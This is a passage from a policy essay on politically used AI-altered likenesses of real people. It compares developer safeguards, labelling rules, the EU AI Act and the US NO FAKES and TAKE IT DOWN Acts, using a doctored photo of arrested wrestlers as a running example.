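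However, Daepp and colleagues use "deepfake" only for derogatory portrayals that hide their use of AI. They use "auth fakes" for serious portrayals that a candidate authorises without making the use of AI obvious. A flattering auth fake can be appropriated likeness, so a shortage of deepfakes in their sense doesn't mean the tactic is rare. They also found that Indian creators often made the use of AI obvious, for example with a cartoonish style, to avoid legal trouble and protect their reputations. Such pictures would mostly fall outside the study's category because they don't deceive anyone.

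The interviews are still a useful check on the press record. The fieldwork in Taiwan took place in December 2023 and January 2024, within the period Marchal and colleagues covered, and people whose job was to look for political fakes weren't finding many. But the researchers recruited interviewees through experts and personal referrals, and someone who had secretly made a damaging fake would have good reason not to mention it.

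### Counting new cases

To measure a comparable trend, someone would have to apply the study's questions to later incidents. The 499 incidents in *A Closer Look* would be a practical place to start, because the coded list is public. A researcher could select the images labelled malicious, remove the sexual material, and check whether each remaining image shows a real person. Candidates' own undisclosed pictures might need a separate search, since coders may not have labelled them malicious.

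Language models could do the first sort of a larger collection. The MIT tracker already uses them to classify incidents, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared eight models with expert human reviewers. The distinction between static and active depictions would need the same kind of test because human coders are most likely to disagree about it.

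Anyone tallying cases should count each one once, however many media it involves, and date it by when it happened, since a database can add it years later. One record from the winter of 2025–26 concerns videos from the 2020 Delhi election. Separate totals for the table's looser definition and the fuller one would also help, so that the first could be compared with the study's 20 cases and the second with the 12 to 14 that remain when the static condition applies.

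## Which responses fit the tactic

Most cases of appropriated likeness in the study were meant to sway public opinion and took little skill to make. Marchal and colleagues point out that undisclosed campaign pictures and similar low-level misuse often don't violate the terms of the tools used to make them. A developer that enforced its terms perfectly would still let many of these pictures through.

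The paper's advice is mainly for developers and the public. It recommends safeguards in the models and "prebunking", or warning people about a form of manipulation before they encounter it. It supports restricting particular capabilities only where the risk is high and other measures fall short, and it calls detection tools and watermarks "far from panaceas". It says little about legal remedies for the person shown, which Congress has since spent considerable time on.

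### Making the picture

Marchal and colleagues mention removing harmful material from training data and refusing certain prompts as safeguards against misuse such as NCII. Requests for such material often reveal their purpose. Appropriated likeness is harder to catch because the picture may contain nothing offensive. A filter can refuse a prompt for Donald Trump kissing Anthony Fauci because it names two public figures. But a request to make the people in an uploaded photograph smile includes no names or suspicious words, and most people who make it only want a nicer picture.

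A developer could stop its tool from editing faces at all. That would prevent edits like the wrestlers' smiles, but it would also remove the main reason to use an app like FaceApp. The study acknowledges this conflict, noting that much misuse relies on capabilities, such as photorealism, that developers are working hard to improve. An altered smile would rarely count as high risk in advance, because the harm depends on a caption that someone writes later.

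Usage rules can cover more than filters do. OpenAI's ban on deceptive uses of a likeness without consent covers the wrestlers' photograph. But OpenAI has to learn about the picture before it can enforce the ban, and people usually post such pictures outside its services. Rules based on consent also don't apply to politicians who approve flattering fakes of themselves. And a campaign that runs its own image model, as Sergio Massa's did in Argentina, has no outside company checking its prompts.

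### Labelling it

Marchal and Xu listed the steps Google had taken by August 2024, most of which concerned labels. YouTube had begun requiring creators to disclose realistic work they had meaningfully altered or generated, and Google required election advertisers to do the same. Google had also joined the steering committee of C2PA, a coalition developing a standard for Content Credentials, which are tamper-resistant records of how a file was made and edited. It was adding SynthID, its tool for making AI-generated content easier to identify, to more products.

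Disclosure rules rely on the uploader to say that a picture was altered, and someone who wants to pass off a doctored photograph as evidence has no reason to do so. Content Credentials and watermarks avoid that problem if the editing tool adds them automatically, but many tools don't, and a screenshot doesn't preserve the attached Content Credentials.

The 2026 US midterms tested whether campaigns label their AI content. Fortune reported in October that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% of them carried no disclosure. The count covers only videos, and some didn't show real people, so the figure isn't a failure rate for appropriated likeness. The uses ranged from stand-ins for stock footage to an invented monologue by a Texas Senate candidate. But campaigns are much easier to identify and hold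 responsible than anonymous posters, so if campaigns often leave out labels, anonymous posters will probably do no better.

Labels can also be too vague to help. "Altered with AI" would have been an accurate label for the wrestlers' photograph, but viewers still wouldn't have known whether the app had changed the smiles or the lighting.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires anyone who uses an AI system to produce a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial. The Act's definition of a deepfake includes still images that resemble existing people and would falsely appear authentic, so it covers appropriated likeness more directly than most laws do. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. It exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a supporter who doctored a photograph at home might not have to label it, though a campaign would. For evidently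 satirical or artistic work, a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work is enough.

### Removing it

In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 already makes it a crime to publish sexually explicit images of people without their consent, whether real or AI-generated, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. Senator Amy Klobuchar, who wrote the law with Senator Ted Cruz, welcomed its signing in Tech Policy Press' *Transcript Senate Holds Hearing on AI Deepfakes and the NO FAKES Act*. The Act applies only to intimate images, which the study counts under separate tactics, so it covers almost no appropriated likeness.

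The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 4591, would give every individual, famous or not, the right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. The right would last at least ten years after the person's death, and up to 70 if the heirs renew it and keep using the likeness publicly.

The bill defines a digital replica as a newly created, computer-generated and "highly realistic" representation, which can be a still image, that is readily identifiable as a particular person. The definition applies only if the person never appeared in the original, or if they did and someone materially altered the "fundamental character" of the performance or appearance.

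The fake pictures of Trump embracing Fauci easily meet this definition because the scene never happened. It is less certain whether an edited photograph does. In the wrestlers' picture, only a few mouths were changed, which a court might consider trivial if it looked at the amount of editing. But the edit added smiles to a group under arrest, which would be a very material change if the court looked at what the picture conveyed about the people in it. The second reading seems better because the bill refers to the character of the person's appearance, not the amount of editing, but no court has ruled on it.

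The definition also differs from the study's category in that it includes voices and video and leaves out unrealistic pictures, such as the Soviet-style poster of Massa. It doesn't mention AI, so it might cover a photograph that someone retouched by hand on a computer.

The bill summarised in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* (Donaldson, 2026) makes people liable for a replica if they make it available to the public. The summary, from a law firm, instead describes liability for people who "produce or distribute" a replica. Under the bill, someone who adds a smile to a friend's photograph and keeps it on their phone would not be liable. Toolmakers are liable only for products that are designed or marketed for making unauthorised replicas of specifically identified people, or that have little other commercial use, so the maker of a general photo editor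 should be safe.

To have a picture removed under the bill, the person shown would have to send the platform a signed notice that identifies the picture and states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised and that no exception applies. To keep its legal protection, the platform would then have to remove the picture "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible". Unlike the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the bill doesn't set a deadline in hours.

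Sites that mainly host users' uploads must also remove later uploads that match the picture's digital fingerprint, an identifier computed from the file. The platform chooses the method, but it must be one that practically never confuses two different files. This protects unrelated pictures from removal but can let altered copies through. A cryptographic hash, one method the bill names, gives a completely different result if someone crops or resaves the picture. Copies posted before the site processed the notice would need their own notices.

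The person who posted the picture can send a counter-notice, but this takes more effort than filing the complaint. The complainant can sign electronically, while the poster must sign on paper in front of a notary. The poster must also provide contact details, make a statement under penalty of perjury and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. The platform may restore the picture after at least 14 days, unless the complainant sues. If the picture is political, the campaign may be over by then.

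Anyone who knowingly misrepresents the facts in a notice or counter-notice owes $25,000, or the actual damages and legal costs if those are higher. Failing to consider in good faith whether an exception applies counts as a knowing misrepresentation. The penalty should discourage careless complaints, at least from people who can be found and made to pay.

### Compensating the person shown

The older remedy is the right of publicity. *The NO FAKES Act is a real threat to free expression*, from the US free speech group FIRE, notes that most states recognise this right but have traditionally limited it to commercial settings such as advertising and merchandise. A protester usually can't use it to sue over a photograph doctored to discredit a protest. Only four of the study's 20 cases had an obvious financial goal, so the right of publicity would not cover most of the category. Defamation law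 could help in some of the other cases.

The NO FAKES Act wouldn't require a commercial purpose. The injured person could claim actual damages plus the profits from the replica, or these fixed amounts if they were higher:

| Who is liable | Fixed amount |
|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 per work |
| A platform that made a good-faith effort to comply | $25,000 per work |
| A platform that didn't | $5,000 per display, copy, transmission or instance, up to $750,000 per work |
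| Any other organisation | $25,000 per work |

A platform that made no good-faith effort would reach the cap at 150 copies. Displays and transmissions count too, so one picture that 150 people viewed might be enough. The cap applies only to the fixed amount, so a victim who proved greater losses could recover more. A court could also add punitive damages for wilful conduct.

Individuals would mostly be liable for the $5,000, and only if they knew the picture was an unauthorised replica or deliberately avoided finding out. People who shared it believing it was real would owe nothing. This is fair, but a convincing fake spreads largely through such people, so the victim would have to find whoever made it. The bill lets a complainant subpoena a platform for the poster's identity, which could help if the platform knows it and the poster also made the picture.

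Labelling a fake as AI-generated is not a defence under the NO FAKES bill. The EU rule requires disclosure, so a campaign that posted a realistic fake of an opponent with a clear AI label could comply with it and still owe damages under NO FAKES. If the campaign posted an unlabelled fake of its own candidate, with the candidate's approval, it could break the EU rule but owe nothing under NO FAKES. An approved fake can still be appropriated likeness, so a law based on consent can't cover the whole category.

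### The dispute over satire

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026, although Donaldson reports that some senators still worried about its effect on legitimate speech. On 30 September, its Republican co-sponsor, Marsha Blackburn, tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and Cruz blocked it. To pass, the bill needs either an ordinary vote or Cruz's agreement.

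According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), Cruz had voted for the bill in committee but thought it wasn't ready. He asked whether it might cover satire from The Onion, or AI images and videos like those President Trump shares. Blackburn replied that the bill didn't threaten free speech and presented it as a tool against online scams that would clearly be illegal offline. Chris Coons, its Democratic co-sponsor, called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

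Neither Cruz nor Blackburn fully answers the other's argument. The bill reaches well beyond scams, since it covers any realistic replica that someone shares without permission. But it exempts "bona fide commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, or parody" where the use is consistent with the public interest. It also has exceptions for relevant use in genuine news reports, for documentaries and biographical works that don't pass off the replica as authentic, and for fleeting uses. None of these exceptions applies to sexually explicit material.

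They mainly disagree about who decides whether a joke is "bona fide", and what happens to the picture in the meantime. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that "bona fide" and "public interest" are limits that the First Amendment doesn't contain. It points out that Senator Peter Welch, a co-sponsor, told the committee that the bill was needed to stop an AI ad attacking a Vermont congresswoman because the ad "was not satire". Welch's view wouldn't bind a court, but it is good evidence that politicians would try to use the law against criticism of politicians.

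FIRE makes a related argument about an earlier version of the bill. It says platforms that risk penalties for leaving a picture up will remove it without examining the complaint, so a single objection can suppress lawful speech. EFF, a digital rights group, likewise warns of a "heckler's veto". FIRE's main example, a teacher sued over a realistic video of Ronald Reagan, is weaker under the current text, which exempts accredited nonprofit educational institutions and their staff when they have no commercial purpose. The counter-notice procedure is also new. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), a press release from Blackburn's office, presents it as a protection for free speech.

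The criticism of the platforms' incentives still seems right. A platform that reasonably believes a picture isn't a digital replica owes only actual damages if it is wrong. The bill gives no such protection to a platform that recognises a fake but reasonably believes it is satire, so removing the picture is safer for the platform even when the joke is obvious. Extending the protection to the bill's exceptions, such as satire, would answer much of this criticism without weakening the case against deceptive pictures.

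YouTube, TikTok and OpenAI endorse the bill, according to the same press release. This suggests that large companies expect to manage its removal duties, but it offers little reassurance to the people whose posts they would remove. The White House also favours a federal law of this kind. In a passage from its AI framework, quoted in *Unanimous Senate Action Advances NO FAKES Act* by the RIAA, the US recording industry's trade body, it asks for "clear exceptions for parody, satire, news reporting" and for protection against abuse of the law to stifle speech.

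A draft that the Danish government published in 2025 would have used copyright law to stop people from sharing realistic digital imitations of someone's appearance or voice without consent, again with an exception for satire and parody. A bill followed in October 2026. The Danish approach depends on permission, like NO FAKES and unlike the EU's disclosure duty, so it would also miss candidates who approve fakes of themselves.

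### Preparing the audience

Unlike all these measures, prebunking doesn't require anyone to find the picture or its maker. It shows people how a kind of manipulation works so that they recognise it later. Marchal and Xu report that Jigsaw has made prebunking videos, and that its research found they can improve resistance to misinformation at scale. Prebunking could also help with pictures that the person shown has approved, which consent-based removal laws don't cover.

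For appropriated likeness, though, a general warning has limited use. Viewers can learn from it that a real photograph may contain a false detail, but not which photograph or detail. It may also make them doubt genuine pictures. Marchal and colleagues describe a related problem, the "liar's dividend", in which prominent people dismiss damaging but authentic evidence as AI-generated. A prebunking campaign about doctored photographs should therefore teach people to look for the original or an earlier version, not just to be suspicious.

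### Which of these would have helped the wrestlers

The right of publicity and the TAKE IT DOWN Act would not have helped the wrestlers, because their picture was neither an advertisement nor sexually explicit. A filter on prompts would have had little to detect. An automatic label from the editing app could have helped if the platform had displayed it, because viewers would have seen it with the picture without having to rely on the maker's honesty.

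A removal law like NO FAKES would probably have helped more. The bill doesn't limit the right to Americans, although the sharing must affect US commerce. The wrestlers could have sent a notice to a US platform without first finding out who made the picture, but the platform would have had to accept that a smile changed the fundamental character of their appearance. The people who shared the picture might have called it political commentary, but presenting a false photograph as proof doesn't fit "bona fide" commentary well. Even a notice sent that evening would have come after many people had seen the picture.

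The wrestlers also had an advantage that many victims lack. The unaltered photograph was already online, so they could have attached it to the notice, and anyone at the platform could have compared the two images in a few seconds. Victims can't do this when a model has generated the whole scene, because no original exists.
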